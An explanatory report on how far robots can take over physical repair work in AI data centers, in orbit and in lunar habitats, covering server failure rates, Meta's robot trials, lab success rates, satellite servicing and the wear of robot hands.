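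Drives, fans and power supplies often slide out of a server without tools, so a simple gripper might manage them. Repairs inside the server are much harder. To replace a processor, a technician takes off the heat sink, cleans away the old thermal paste and lowers the new chip onto a socket with thousands of fine contacts. In Epoch AI's survey, no robot had yet attempted even the full task of connecting the cables inside a desktop PC.

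Replacing a transformer requires heavy lifting gear and qualified electricians more than dexterity, and the electricity company may have to agree to the shutdown.

### Finding the broken part

Software already does much of the work around a repair. Wen, Markowitz and colleagues (2026), in *HardwareDx*, describe how Google handles a faulty AI server:

1. Monitoring software notices errors and takes the server offline.
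2. A set of stress tests runs for many hours.
3. Diagnostic software uses the results to pick out the faulty part from more than 100 that a technician can replace.
4. A technician does the repair that the software prescribes.
5. The server goes through the tests again. If it fails, the software prescribes the next repair on its list, and after too many rounds an expert takes over.

For a faulty central processor, the list is to reseat it, then swap it, then swap the motherboard. Many failures need only one reseat.

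Diagnosis can spare a robot a lot of unnecessary handling. Suppose two of a server's GPUs, the processors that do most of the computing in AI, can no longer be detected. If both are on the same chain of internal connections, Google's software usually attributes the fault to the chain. If they are on separate chains, it attributes the fault to the GPUs or the board that holds them. A robot without this information might pull out two healthy GPUs, which are expensive and easy to damage.

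The newest version of the software diagnosed 93.9% of cases on servers with NVIDIA's H100 chips, up from 83.1% under the old system of hand-written rules. On servers with a new Google chip, it diagnosed 82.8%. The average time to get a server working again fell by 18.3% for the H100 servers and 16.1% for the Google ones. The H100 figure is based on only 225 repairs, and the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 33%.

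Only the fourth step needs hands, but much of the delay comes just before it. Wen and colleagues write that servers wait longer for a technician than they spend in testing. A robot stationed in the hall could remove most of that wait, and it wouldn't have to be quick. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from a company that runs thousands of GPUs, describes a test of 2 to 2.5 hours that the company's repaired servers must pass before returning to service. If a robot took 20 minutes over a swap that takes a person five, the server would return only slightly later.

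### How often AI servers fail

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on training one of its language models, contains the best-known failure count. Over 54 days on 16,384 GPUs, the training run stopped unexpectedly 419 times. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of the interruptions, the GPUs' built-in memory caused 72, and network switches and cables caused 35. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems accounted for about 78% of the total.

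That is about eight interruptions a day. If they rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a site with 100,000 GPUs would have about 47 a day. If every one of them needed a physical repair and robots could do 95% of the repairs, two or three a day would still need a person.

Meta has since published a lower interruption rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) reports 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day for a job on about 32,000 GPUs, compared with 3.8 for the Llama 3 run, at eight GPUs to a server. But the same paper estimates that a job on 100,000 GPUs would fail every 18 minutes, or 80 times a day, far more than the new rate implies. Failures may grow faster than the number of servers because a larger job also depends on more switches and on links between buildings.

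Outside the biggest companies, Lablup recorded 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer NVIDIA B200 GPUs in South Korea (*From Detection to Recovery*, 2026). Scaled to 100,000 GPUs, the rate could be between about 36 and 98 failures a day from chance alone, because the count is so small.

| Basis for the estimate | Failures a day at 100,000 GPUs | Left over if robots fix 95% |
| --- | --- | --- |
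| Meta's newer rate per server | 29 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 count | 47 | 2.4 |
| Lablup's cluster | 61 | 3.1 |
| Meta's estimate for a single large job | 80 | 4.0 |

Network links seem to fail less often than servers. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) cites figures from Alibaba, where 0.057% of links and 0.051% of rack switches fail each month. At that rate, a site with 100,000 links would lose about two a day. The figure of 55 link failures a day at the imaginary site looks pessimistic by comparison, unless links flap much more often than they fail outright.

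### How many failures need hands

One good repair can prevent many interruptions, because a single faulty machine can cause several. In Meta's newer count, servers that produced wrong numbers caused 37 interruptions, and engineers traced all 37 to seven machines. In Lablup's cluster, three of the 63 servers accounted for more than half of the times operators kept a server out of a job.

Many faults also clear up without anyone touching the machine. Ten of Lablup's 17 failures came with an NVIDIA error code, and the recommended response to each code was to restart the program, reset the GPU or reboot the server. The hardware may still have been faulty, since a worn part may work for a while after a reset. The company behind the Beam model tracks machines that fail repeatedly for this reason. Its repairs start with a reboot and may end with handing the server to the vendor.

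Companies' claims about automatic repair can be misleading. The Llama 3 report says that the training run needed significant manual intervention only three times, but this refers to keeping the run going. Software can do that by swapping in a healthy server, though somebody may still have to repair the broken one.

*Large Scale Studies of Memory, Storage, and Network Failures* (2019), a study of Facebook's network, found that automated repair software fixed 99.7% of failures in rack switches. But at least one in twelve of the software's repairs involved sending the problem to a technician. In 4.5% of repairs, the software collected the details of a broken fan and alerted a technician, and in another 4% it assigned a technician to a device that had stopped responding.

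In Meta's newer count, about 60% of the 678 interruptions are in categories that name a part, such as memory, drives, cables or cooling. At a site with 100,000 GPUs, that would be 17 a day, which is a rough estimate of the physical work that remains. The estimate is probably somewhat high, because some of the drive failures came from a bug in the drives' built-in software and some memory errors disappear after a restart. But a few crashes that Meta classifies as software problems may have started with bad hardware.

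IBM's failure rates suggest a similar number. According to *ReviveMoE* (2026), hardware in IBM's AI clusters failed at a rate of 2 to 5% a month, and many failures needed repair by the vendor. If those percentages refer to servers, a site with 12,500 servers, enough for 100,000 GPUs, would have between 8 and 21 hardware failures a day.

GPU memory caused 155 of Meta's 678 interruptions, more than anything else, and is one of the harder faults to repair. The memory sits in the same package as the processor, so when it fails permanently, a technician has to replace the whole GPU, which usually means opening the server. Switches and cables, the target of most robot trials so far, caused only 36 interruptions.

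### What happens to the repairs that robots can't do

If robots fixed 95% of 17 faults a day, they would leave roughly 310 servers broken over a year, or 2.5% of the site. The operator could switch those servers off and leave them. *Story of Two GPUs* (2025) projects that large AI jobs would need 5 to 20% more machines than they use, to cover failures, so another 2.5% would be expensive but plausible.

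Better software reduces the training time lost to broken servers. In ordinary large-scale training, every GPU stops when one fails. At 100,000 GPUs, each stall lasts about ten minutes and a new one starts every 18 minutes, so the GPUs would do useful work only 44% of the time. Salpekar and colleagues split the job into several copies that train side by side, so that when a server fails, only its copy has to restart. This cut the average stall to three minutes and raised useful time to 80%.

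Two or three failed repairs a day are therefore much less of an obstacle than they sound. If a fault stays inside one server, a person doesn't have to come the same day and may not need to come at all. Being able to wait doesn't help if the robot damages something else during the attempt, or if the broken part serves a whole row of racks.

### Meta's trials

The most detailed public account of repair robots in working data centers is a WIRED article from August 2026, based on interviews with current and former Meta workers. As TechRepublic summarizes it, Meta is testing machines from three suppliers:

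- Two robots from Watney Robotics, each with two arms, have been practicing cabling at the company's campus in Altoona, Iowa, since June 2025.
- An arm made by Kinova switches servers off and on.
- Robots from ABB reseat components at the Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio. Techstrong IT describes them as four-wheeled machines with six-axis arms.

While these projects attempt actual repairs, Meta's more established robots move racks and track inventory. In 2023 Meta showed motorized carts that could move racks weighing up to 1,500 kg, according to TechRadar's *Facebook is trialing robots that can autonomously move massive computer racks*. Rack movers now work at several sites alongside a wheeled inventory robot. Using robots to move racks spares people from injury and could bring a repair robot its spare parts, but it requires finding a route rather than handling connectors.

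Inspection is also easier than repair, although Meta's inventory robot isn't very good at it yet. Its camera is grayscale, so it can't tell a green status light from a red one. A color camera should fix this cheaply. Servers can also report many faults over the network, so having a robot read their lights is less useful than it might seem.

Operators can restart most modern servers remotely through a small management computer built into each one. A robot arm is useful for switching power when that computer has also stopped working, or for equipment that never had one. Meta has used a simple device that presses a Mac Mini's power button on command.

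Cabling and reseating are harder, and the robots were still slower than technicians at both tasks and needed supervision. The Watney machines had been in Altoona for more than a year by then. tbreak reports that Meta declined to comment on the trials. None of the coverage gives a success rate, so we can't tell whether the robots were close to working alone or still failing most of the time.

Some of the other limits have little to do with hands. Meta's robots have to stop to recharge, and they struggle with corners and cables on the floor. People have to open doors for them and move some of them between buildings. A company that builds its own data centers could fix most of this with automatic doors, clear floors and a few extra robots, without waiting for better grippers.

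Dense cabling is a more serious limit. Meta has acknowledged internally that robots can't yet handle the intensive cabling in NVIDIA's GB300 systems, which are large AI machines. NVIDIA's newer trays have almost no cables inside, but fibers must still connect the racks to the network.

One Meta worker told WIRED that a robot able to swap cables could eventually do up to 80% of the work in some roles. This is one employee's guess, and it assumes that the robot works. Even if it is right, a team of ten would still have enough work for two people. Helen Oleynikova, who runs the robotics company Exclaim Robotics, said there had been "a lot of pilots and demos, but no provable working solution" in the industry.

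### Published success rates

tbreak reports that Microsoft, Google and Amazon are also exploring robots for data centers, including for rack work and recycling parts. Of the three, Microsoft has published the most useful number, 25 successes in 30 attempts at reseating a transceiver. Two laboratory experiments from July 2026 give a rough comparison with other connectors.

The *Industrial Dexterity Benchmark*, from the chipmaker Analog Devices, had a robot unplug a fiber connector, press it against a cleaning pad and plug it back in. Researchers trained it on about 100 demonstrations of each phase. The best version scored 76%, but the score counts grasping and inserting separately, so a robot that grasped every connector and inserted none would have scored 50%. Versions with a good view of the scene grasped the connector 88 to 98% of the time, so the best version must have finished the whole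 job in only about 54 to 65% of its 48 trials.

The test setting was also easy. Every port around the target was empty because the gripper was too clumsy to work between neighboring cables. The cleaning phase always succeeded, but the pad was a 3D-printed stand-in, and the robot only had to press hard enough for long enough, with no check of whether the fiber was clean.

Small changes to the setup also made the robot fail. It failed when somebody removed a red block that had been in the background during training, and again when the cable along its arm hung differently. Cropping the camera images solved the first problem, and a pulley that kept the cable in place solved the second. A live data hall changes all the time, though, and cropping can't exclude the cables that the robot needs to see.

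The other experiment, in *GaP* (2026), went better. A robot plugged USB-C cables into a seven-port panel and succeeded in 121 of 130 attempts (93%), taking about 30 seconds each. It lines the plug up by eye, then touches the panel and works from a one-centimeter-square grid of possible positions to allow for small camera errors. To remove a cable, it wiggles the plug twice a second while pulling.

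At a 93% success rate per cable, the robot would fill all seven ports correctly about 60% of the time. It completed six of the ten runs in which it had to fill every port in order. If it had to unplug seven cables to slide out a server and then plug them back in, it would leave at least one loose in about four jobs out of ten, unless it noticed and tried again.

None of these results is good enough for an unstaffed site. The robots did different jobs under different conditions, so their percentages can't be compared directly. Microsoft's 83% is probably the most impressive, because its robot was the only one that had to push aside clutter like that in a working data center.

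### Jobs that would still bring a person to the site

Even if robots learn to swap every module and cable, people would probably still have to come to the site for years to do a few jobs. Most of these jobs involve faults that spread beyond one server.

Valves can isolate a coolant leak with nobody there, but the rest of the repair is plumbing in a tight space. Someone has to find the source of the leak, which may not be where the liquid is dripping, then replace the hose or seal, refill the pipe, let the air out and test it under pressure. They must also decide which wet parts are still safe to switch on. None of the trials WIRED described includes anything like this.

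Such faults are rare. Cooling caused two of Meta's 678 interruptions. At the newer failure rate, that share would mean one cooling interruption about every 12 days at a site with 100,000 GPUs. Two events are too few for a reliable estimate, and some cooling problems don't need a plumber. The count also excludes faults that never interrupt a job, for example when a spare pump takes over from a broken one. Still, cooling faults alone could easily require someone to visit a large site every month.

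Pumps, large fans and electrical switchgear are poor targets for automation because they are heavy and a data center has fewer of them than servers. A robot that replaces transceivers can be used every day, while one built to replace a particular pump might be used twice a year. Transformers fail even less often, and a crew with a crane can replace one, which no machine in these trials could attempt.

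Some repair work happens outside the data center. When a fiber between data centers breaks, the company that leases out the line usually sends a team to find and repair the break, which may mean digging up a road. Even if robots could do every repair inside a data center, it could still lose its connection if an excavator cut a fiber several miles away.

With spare equipment, such as a second pump and a second power feed, the operator can leave many of these emergency repairs until the contractors' next monthly visit and have them all done at once. The halls might then be empty on most days, perhaps well before robots can do the difficult repairs. That would save a lot of labor, but the site still wouldn't count as unattended. Meta seems to expect to need such workers, since it is setting up programs to train thousands of electrical, mechanical and plumbing workers a year while it tests the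 robots.

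## Repair work in space

Most spacecraft never get a repair visit, unlike data centers, where operators can leave the hardest repairs for the contractors' next visit. Apart from work on space stations, nobody has repaired anything in orbit by hand since 2009. Satellite makers therefore install spare systems and as much fuel as the satellite can carry, which adds weight, complexity and cost, according to *RSGS*, a page from the US defense research agency DARPA.

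### How space changes the job

A robot arm bolted to a floor can push as hard as its motors allow, but in orbit the push also moves the robot. If a free-floating 200 kg robot presses on a connector with 40 newtons for one second, it drifts away at 20 cm per second. So the robot has to grip the spacecraft before it starts work. Even then, swinging a heavy arm turns both of them slightly, and either the robot or the spacecraft has to correct for it.

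Weightlessness makes large parts easier to carry. They keep their inertia, though, so a robot that sets a 200 kg battery moving also has to stop it.

Spacecraft in low orbit pass between sunlight and shadow about 16 times a day, and the temperature of exposed surfaces can change by 200°C. An aluminum module as wide as an optical transceiver would widen by about 0.06 mm over that range. That is more than half the total clearance in the tightest slot the transceiver standard allows, so a warm spare might not fit a cold slot. Ordinary grease evaporates in a vacuum, and motors have no air to cool them. Radiation can corrupt a computer's memory or destroy its circuits.

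Spares are scarce because each one needs a launch, and a dropped part can become dangerous debris. A 10-gram screw that hits a satellite at 10 km per second has as much energy as a small car at 70 miles per hour. Even human astronauts lose tools. In 2008, one who was repairing a joint on the International Space Station let go of a tool bag, which orbited for months before it burned up.

### Signal delay

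A person on Earth steering a robot in space sees each contact late, and the command to stop takes just as long to reach the robot. The table gives the minimum round-trip signal time at the speed of light, how far a gripper moving at 1 cm per second would travel in that time after contact, and how much force that would add on a soft mount with a stiffness of 2 newtons per millimeter.

| Location | Round trip | Travel after contact | Added force |
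| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Geosynchronous orbit | 0.24 seconds | 2.4 mm | 5 newtons |
| Low orbit, through a relay satellite | 0.5 seconds | 5 mm | 10 newtons |
| Moon | 2.6 seconds | 26 mm | 52 newtons |
| Mars at its closest | 6 minutes | 3.7 meters | Not meaningful |
| Mars at its farthest | 45 minutes | 27 meters | Not meaningful |

A spacecraft in low orbit is only a few hundred kilometers up, but it soon passes out of sight of any one ground station. The space station therefore communicates through relay satellites in geosynchronous orbit, about 36,000 km up, where satellites circle Earth at the same rate as it rotates. Its signals take longer because they travel this indirect route.

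People can do delicate work by remote control despite a short delay. In February 2024, surgeons in Nebraska used a small surgical robot aboard the station to cut rubber bands that stood in for human tissue, with a delay of roughly 0.5 to 0.75 seconds.

An operator on Earth controlling a robot at the Moon has to make a small movement, wait to see the result and then make another. Researchers at MIT described this strategy in the 1960s. It works well enough for driving, and Soviet crews on Earth drove two rovers across the Moon this way in the early 1970s. Plugging in a connector is harder, because a force of 52 newtons would exceed NVIDIA's 40-newton limit for its cables. The operator could slow the gripper to 1 mm per second, which would cut the added force to about 5 newtons, or let the robot stop by itself when it touches something.

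If a repair takes 200 small movements, waiting for signals adds about nine minutes at the Moon and between 20 hours and six days at Mars. Continuous steering therefore becomes impractical for contact work somewhere between geosynchronous orbit and the Moon, and for all work at Mars. Space Daily reports that the risk of communication glitches already rules out real-time teleoperation of servicing robots in space.

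### The human benchmark

Astronauts visited the Hubble Space Telescope five times between 1993 and 2009 and made 23 spacewalks to repair and upgrade it. Hubble's designers had expected this and gave it handrails, doors and instruments that astronauts could slide out whole.

The last visit to the Hubble Space Telescope included a repair that the designers had not planned for. A spectrograph had lost a power supply, and the replacement had to go inside the instrument. A handrail blocked the way because one of its bolts had stripped. Engineers on the ground tried pulling the rail off a duplicate, and Michael Massimino then tore the real one loose by hand. Wearing pressurized gloves, he removed more than 100 small screws, with a specially made plate over the cover to catch each one. The spacewalk lasted about eight hours, and the spectrograph worked again.

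NASA considered sending a robot to Hubble after the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003. A National Academies panel concluded in 2004 that a robot was unlikely to be ready and succeed before the telescope failed, and recommended sending astronauts instead.

### Dextre and the refueling tests

Dextre, a two-armed Canadian robot, has worked outside the space station since 2008. Each arm has seven joints and ends in a gripper with a built-in socket wrench, camera and lights. Controllers in Houston and near Montreal operate it, mostly by sending a planned movement and checking the result. Dextre moves only one arm at a time, partly for stability.

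The robot Dextre made its first full repair in late August 2011, replacing a failed circuit-breaker box in about two days. An astronaut could have done the job in part of one spacewalk, but spacewalks take long preparation and put people at risk. Dextre could work while the crew slept. The box had a fitting made for the robot's gripper, so Dextre didn't have to hold an awkward shape or handle a loose cable.

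In a larger job in January 2017, controllers used Dextre to move heavy batteries in the station's power system, and astronauts went outside to finish the installation.

NASA's Robotic Refueling Mission tested Dextre on parts that were not designed for robots. The test box, about the size of a washing machine, arrived in July 2011 and carried the same kinds of caps, valves and safety wires as ordinary satellites. Technicians close these before launch and don't expect anyone to open them again. Dextre used four purpose-built tools to cut wires about half a millimeter thick and unscrew the caps. In January 2013, at the end of a 12-day test, it pumped 1.7 liters of ethanol through a valve.

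That is still the best evidence that a robot under ground control can do fine work on unprepared hardware in orbit. But the engineers knew the exact position of every part, and the box was firmly attached to the station. On a real satellite, insulation may have shifted or a cap may have stuck after 15 years in space. A follow-up mission was supposed to transfer liquid methane, but its cooling system failed in April 2019 and the methane had to be vented before any was transferred.

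### Robonaut 2

The humanoid Robonaut 2 was an attempt to avoid special fittings altogether. It had hands with fingers and worked inside the station, where the switches and handles are designed for people. It arrived in February 2011 without legs. Controllers on the ground could send it commands, and astronauts could steer it with a headset.

Robonaut 2 flipped switches on a practice board, measured the airflow from vents and wiped handrails. None of these tasks was repair work, and the robot never became a regular part of maintenance work.

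NASA sent Robonaut 2 to the International Space Station to save astronauts' time. In 2014 astronauts fitted the robot with legs so that it could climb around the station, but it then developed power faults. Engineers eventually traced them to a missing return path for the electric current, which had been flowing through other parts and damaging them. Astronauts spent hours on the problem without a lasting fix, and the robot went back to Earth in 2018.

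Simpler robots also need astronauts to repair them. *'Just in time for Canada Day'* (Pearlman, 2026) reports that two astronauts spent seven hours outside the station on June 30, 2026, replacing a wrist joint on Canadarm2, the large arm that carries Dextre around.

### Satellite servicing in 2026

The established commercial service for satellites extends their lives without opening them. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit often still works when it runs out of the fuel it needs to hold its position. In February 2020, Northrop Grumman's first Mission Extension Vehicle docked with one such satellite, Intelsat 901, by gripping its engine nozzle, then took over its steering. A second vehicle docked with another Intelsat satellite in April 2021.

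Intelsat reportedly paid about $13 million a year for the first vehicle. At that rate, five years of service would cost around $65 million, while a new satellite can cost hundreds of millions. Most geosynchronous satellites orbit above the equator in nearly the same plane, so a servicing craft can move from one customer to the next with little fuel.

Northrop Grumman's new Mission Robotic Vehicle has two arms with seven joints each (Brown, 2026, *The Mission Robotic Vehicle launched on July 21 with two seven-jointed arms*) and a set of interchangeable tools. DARPA paid for the robotics, and the Naval Research Laboratory built them. The spacecraft launched on July 21, 2026, with three Mission Extension Pods (Spaceflight Now, 2026, *SpaceX launches novel geosynchronous robotic servicing satellite on decade-long mission*). The arms will attach each pod, a small propulsion unit, to a customer's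 satellite. The robot could also inspect satellites, move them and add new equipment.

The trip to geosynchronous orbit takes about a year, so there are no servicing results yet, and the first are unlikely before mid-2027. The program took nine years to reach this stage. Breaking Defense's *DARPA's robotic servicing spacecraft to finally fly this summer* (2026) reports that DARPA began it in 2017, that the original contractor, Maxar, withdrew in 2019, and that Northrop took over in 2020 with a launch planned for 2024.

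NASA canceled its own servicing mission, OSAM-1, in March 2024 after delays. The mission began in 2015 as a plan to refuel Landsat 7, an Earth-observation satellite not designed for refueling. NASA later added a plan to assemble an antenna in orbit. Thomas (2024), in *NASA Cancels Big-Budget Robotic Servicing Demonstration*, puts the mission's funding at $1.5 billion by the time it was canceled.

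NASA attributed the cancellation of OSAM-1 to technical, cost and schedule problems, and the lack of a committed partner. According to SpaceNews, it also cited "a broader community evolution away from refueling unprepared spacecraft". Payload's *NASA Cans OSAM-1 After Maxar Delays* adds that NASA's inspector general had blamed delays on Maxar, which built the body of the spacecraft. Maxar's problems aren't strong evidence about robot dexterity. The lack of a partner is more informative, because it suggests that owners would rather put fuel ports on their next satellites than pay for a robot to cut into old ones.

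The Mission Robotic Vehicle has an easier job than OSAM-1, since attaching a pod doesn't require opening a fuel line. Two Chinese satellites may already have tested refueling in geosynchronous orbit. Companies that track satellites saw the pair appear to dock in 2025, but China hasn't published the results.

### Plans for data centers in orbit

SpaceX asked US regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to one million satellites that would run AI computations. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, gives 2028 as the earliest start. SpaceX has also warned investors that the idea relies on unproven technology and may never be profitable, according to Reuters' *Exclusive-SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026).

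SpaceX seems to intend to replace its satellites rather than repair them. Zlatev (2026) quotes the company's promise of "minimal ongoing operational or maintenance needs" in *SpaceX files to form Orbital Data Center with satellites in cluttered orbit*. SpaceX also told regulators in its *Technical Information to Supplement Schedule S* that the satellites do not conduct proximity operations (deliberate maneuvers close to another spacecraft). A visiting repair robot would have to perform such maneuvers. At the end of its life, each satellite would burn up in the atmosphere or move to a disposal orbit around the Earth or the Sun.

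If the satellites lasted five years, SpaceX would have to launch about 550 a day to keep a million running, and it would have to dispose of the old ones. Converge Digest reports that the company plans for more than 99% of disposals to succeed. At 99%, the first million would leave 10,000 dead satellites in orbit, many of them high enough to stay up for decades or longer. SpaceX's record so far is much better. Its *Consolidated Opposition to Petitions and Response to Comments* (2026) counts one inactive satellite in orbit after more than 20,000 satellite-years of operation.

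Google plans to launch two test satellites with its own AI chips by early 2027. The project, Suncatcher, could lead to clusters of 81 satellites flying within about a kilometer of each other, according to The Next Web. When Google announced the project in 2025, it listed reliability in orbit among the problems it still had to solve. It had also tested a chip in a proton beam, and the chip's memory began to malfunction only at nearly three times the radiation dose Google expected over five years behind shielding. That result is encouraging, but the test didn't cover the ordinary reasons chips fail. Google hasn't committed to a repair robot, and an 81-satellite cluster that lost one satellite would keep almost 99% of its computing power.

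A 2024 white paper from Starcloud, a startup that put an NVIDIA H100 in orbit in November 2025, proposes computing containers that dock to one very large structure with solar panels. Old containers should be easy to swap without disturbing the rest, and the structure should last at least ten years. Starcloud would therefore replace whole modules, much as a robot on the ground might swap a server tray and leave the repair to a workshop. The old container would probably be scrapped, because there is no workshop in orbit.

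### Whether repair in orbit would pay

The case for leaving broken parts in place depends heavily on how often parts break. The next table compares three failure rates over five years with no repairs. One comes from Microsoft's undersea servers. The other two use the earlier estimate of 17 physical faults a day among 100,000 GPUs at Meta's failure rate. One of these assumes that each fault disables a single GPU, and the other that it disables a whole server of eight.

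| Assumed failure rate | Still working after 5 years | Average over 5 years | Extra capacity needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undersea servers | 98% | 99% | 1% |
| AI faults that disable one GPU each | 73% | 86% | 16% |
| AI faults that disable eight GPUs each | 8% | 37% | 171% |

At the undersea failure rate, a repair robot would be a waste of money, while at the worst rate the operator would have to launch almost three times as much hardware as it needed. The actual rate is probably between the two. Meta's count includes repeated problems with the same few machines, and satellite makers test parts for longer than data centers do, but launch vibration and radiation cause failures that servers on the ground don't have. An operator could lose much less hardware by making sure that one dead GPU doesn't disable its seven neighbors.

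Cheap launches favor replacement over repair. The Next Web cites a Google analysis projecting that launch costs may fall below $200 per kilogram by the mid-2030s. At $200 per kilogram, a 1,000 kg satellite carrying 70 chips at $30,000 each would cost $200,000 to launch, and its chips would cost $2.1 million. If a $5,000 pump failed in the first year and stopped the satellite, a robot could save most of that $2.1 million by replacing the pump. If the pump failed in the fifth year, the chips would be nearly obsolete, so the operator would do better to launch a new satellite.

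The robot also has to get there, which is expensive in low orbit. To tilt its orbit by an angle θ, a spacecraft has to change its velocity by

Δv = 2 × v × sin(θ/2),

where v is its orbital speed, about 7.5 km per second. In part of SpaceX's sample layout, each shell has 30 orbital planes. If they are evenly spaced, neighboring planes are tilted by about 6 degrees relative to each other, so moving between them takes roughly 0.8 km per second. A geosynchronous satellite could hold its position for about 15 years on that. A patient robot could save fuel by waiting months for the orbits to drift into line.

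The other part of the layout would suit a robot much better. More than 11,000 satellites would share a single plane, about 4 km apart, so a robot could drift along the line using very little fuel. SpaceX would still have to build the satellites with parts that slide out and something for the robot to grip, and every visit would risk a collision in a crowded orbit. Repair makes more sense for a structure like Starcloud's, where a robot could travel on rails and keep its spares on board.

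### NASA's work on robots for the Moon and Mars

A Moon base can't be thrown away and replaced like a satellite, and it may stand empty for months between crews. Justin Werfel, a roboticist at Harvard, has led work on autonomous robots that repair or replace damaged parts of a habitat. *Robots to help with human habitation in space* (Burrows, 2024) gives his example of a meteorite that breaches the habitat when nobody is there to patch it. *The Repair Maintenance and Fabrication Facility in the Common Habitat Architecture* (Howard, Prater and Stott) argues that missions beyond low orbit will need to repair and even make parts on board.

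The Dexterous Robotics Team at NASA's Johnson Space Center in Houston develops robots for such missions. Its leader, Shaun Azimi, said the team is "not trying to replace human explorers with robots" but wants to make exploration safer and more sustainable (Paul, 2026, *NASA wants to send humanoid robots to the moon*). The team's best-known robot, the humanoid Valkyrie, dates from 2013. A photograph in *Reliable Robots* (Grimm, 2026) shows Valkyrie lifting a duffel bag while a man with a headset and hand controllers appears to steer it.

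NASA tests robots at iMETRO, a facility with full-size mockups of the inside of a spacecraft. In a recent test, a robot arm running software from the company PickNik autonomously found a hatch, turned its lock, opened the heavy door and moved cargo inside. The source for this account, a Russian-language summary of NASA's article titled *NASA испытывает робота Valkyrie для работы на Луне*, gives no success rate. According to the summary, NASA deals with signal delay by having a person give a general command and letting the robot work out the detailed movements. Future habitats would have larger handrails and bright lighting to suit robots as well as astronauts.

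Hart and Dunkelberger built a robot task in a simulation of iMETRO and had it running in the real facility in less than a day. This could save a lot of time if engineers can rehearse a repair on Earth before sending the software to the Moon. But one demonstration doesn't show that the simulation is accurate enough for tight connectors, where small errors in friction matter most.

NASA doesn't seem to have published a date by which robots could maintain a habitat on their own. In *iMETRO (Integrated Mobile Evaluation Testbed for Robotics Operations) Facility*, a description of its test facility, NASA acknowledges that integration difficulties and unknowns are slowing the use of dexterous robots on flight missions. A robot that can open a hatch and carry cargo would be useful between crews, but it may still be unable to replace a failed circuit board behind 100 screws.

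## Who maintains the robots, and how fast they can be built

A robot working alone in a Moon habitat or a data hall will eventually break down too. An unattended site can have new robots delivered, so its robots don't have to repair each other. But if every robot needs a technician once a week, the operator has only replaced visits to fix servers with visits to fix robots. Self-sufficient AI couldn't rely on deliveries from people, so its robots would have to repair other robots and build new ones at least as fast as the old ones wore out.

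### How long hands and gears last

Hands wear out quickly in continuous use. Peng (2026), in *人形机器人的寿命短板*, quotes Dong Qinpeng, who develops robots at the Chinese warehouse automation company Geek+. Dong says a warehouse robot grips something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, while the leading hands last 300,000 to 500,000 grips, or one to two months. These are simple hands with few degrees of freedom. More dexterous ones last between a few weeks and three months in nonstop factory work, according to Zhang Zhengtao, who chairs a company that makes them and spoke to Yang (2026), for *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*

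The hands on Tesla's robots lasted six weeks when the robots practiced sorting parcels, according to 时代周报's *单只成本超6000美元，只能用6周！马斯克也解不开的机器人灵巧手到底难在哪？* (2026), which cites the Chinese outlet LatePost. Each hand cost more than $6,000, and replacement parts for one working robot cost nearly $100,000 a year. Hands probably account for almost all of that, since replacing two every six weeks would cost about $104,000 a year.

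In the worst case in Peng's article, a robot company's hands broke after lifting 5 kg about 50 times. Inspire Robots, which made the hands, calls this an outlier and says its hands have survived up to a million cycles under load. Honda's *Multi-Fingered Hand* reports that a hand with 16 powered joints completed more than 450,000 test cycles, including 24,000 lifts of 5 kg. Honda doesn't say that the hand failed at that point, so it may last longer. But a company's own durability test probably puts less wear on a hand than warehouse work does.

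A repair robot would grip things much less often than a warehouse robot. At a site with 17 physical faults a day, a robot that made 20 grips per repair would make 340 a day, and a hand good for 300,000 grips would last more than two years. Dong also says two-fingered grippers have essentially no lifespan problem. So wear is a modest problem for a machine that swaps transceivers, but a serious one for the factory and mining robots that self-sufficient AI would need.

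Gasgoo's *From Prototypes to Production* notes that the tendons in many dexterous hands stretch and wear, which makes the hands less precise over time. Zhang's company has announced a hand whose tendons take three minutes to replace and cost almost nothing. That would help a technician a lot, but tasks like threading a thin, floppy cord are hard for robots.

There is much less public evidence about gears. On Tesla's earnings call in October 2026, an engineer said the custom gears in its humanoid, Optimus, still raised reliability concerns (Lambert, 2026, *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*). Elon Musk said on the same call that Tesla had to make sure the robot didn't wear out after a month. Fingers are especially difficult because they have to be soft enough for delicate objects and still survive constant rubbing. In December, Musk told shareholders,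 "The robot does not have self-repair" (Park, 2026, *테슬라 로봇 손, 시계 조립하고 산딸기도 살며시*).

A robot's wiring can fail before its fingers do. Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes a robot that worked for more than 1,250 hours at a car plant, loading sheet metal onto a welding fixture. Its forearm failed more than any other part. Figure's next model has no circuit board passing signals to the wrist and no cables that flex as the wrist moves, so a redesign can remove a common fault within one generation. Figure calls the hardware failures "minimal" but doesn't say how many there were, so we can't calculate the average time between failures.

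### Batteries and spare limbs

Robots can already change their own batteries. In a July 2025 video from the Chinese company UBTech, the Walker S2 humanoid walks to a charging station, takes out a flat battery, puts it in a dock and inserts a fresh one (Ngo, 2025, *China debuts world's first humanoid robot that changes its own batteries*). The robot has two batteries, so one can power it while it changes the other. UBTech says the swap takes up to three minutes. Boston Dynamics says Atlas, which runs for about four hours on a charge, can do it in less than three minutes.

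At that rate, swapping batteries takes about 1% of the robot's time. The batteries still wear out. A robot running around the clock would need about 2,200 charges a year, so if each battery lasted 1,000 charges, the robot would use up about two a year.

Changing a battery is much easier than most repairs. The battery is always in the same place, the designers have made it easy to grip, and the robot still has two working arms. A robot with a broken elbow would need help from another robot.

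Nobody seems to have shown one humanoid replacing a broken part on another. The closest thing is hardware that would make such a repair easier. Boston Dynamics says all of Atlas's limbs can be replaced in less than five minutes, but it plans to train its customers' maintenance staff to do this. Hands may be harder to service than whole limbs. In Instrumental's *How Much Complexity Do Humanoid Hands Need for Manufacturing?*, Pras Velagapudi of Agility Robotics says that the more dexterous a hand has to be, the harder it is to make it robust, serviceable and dependable enough for a factory.

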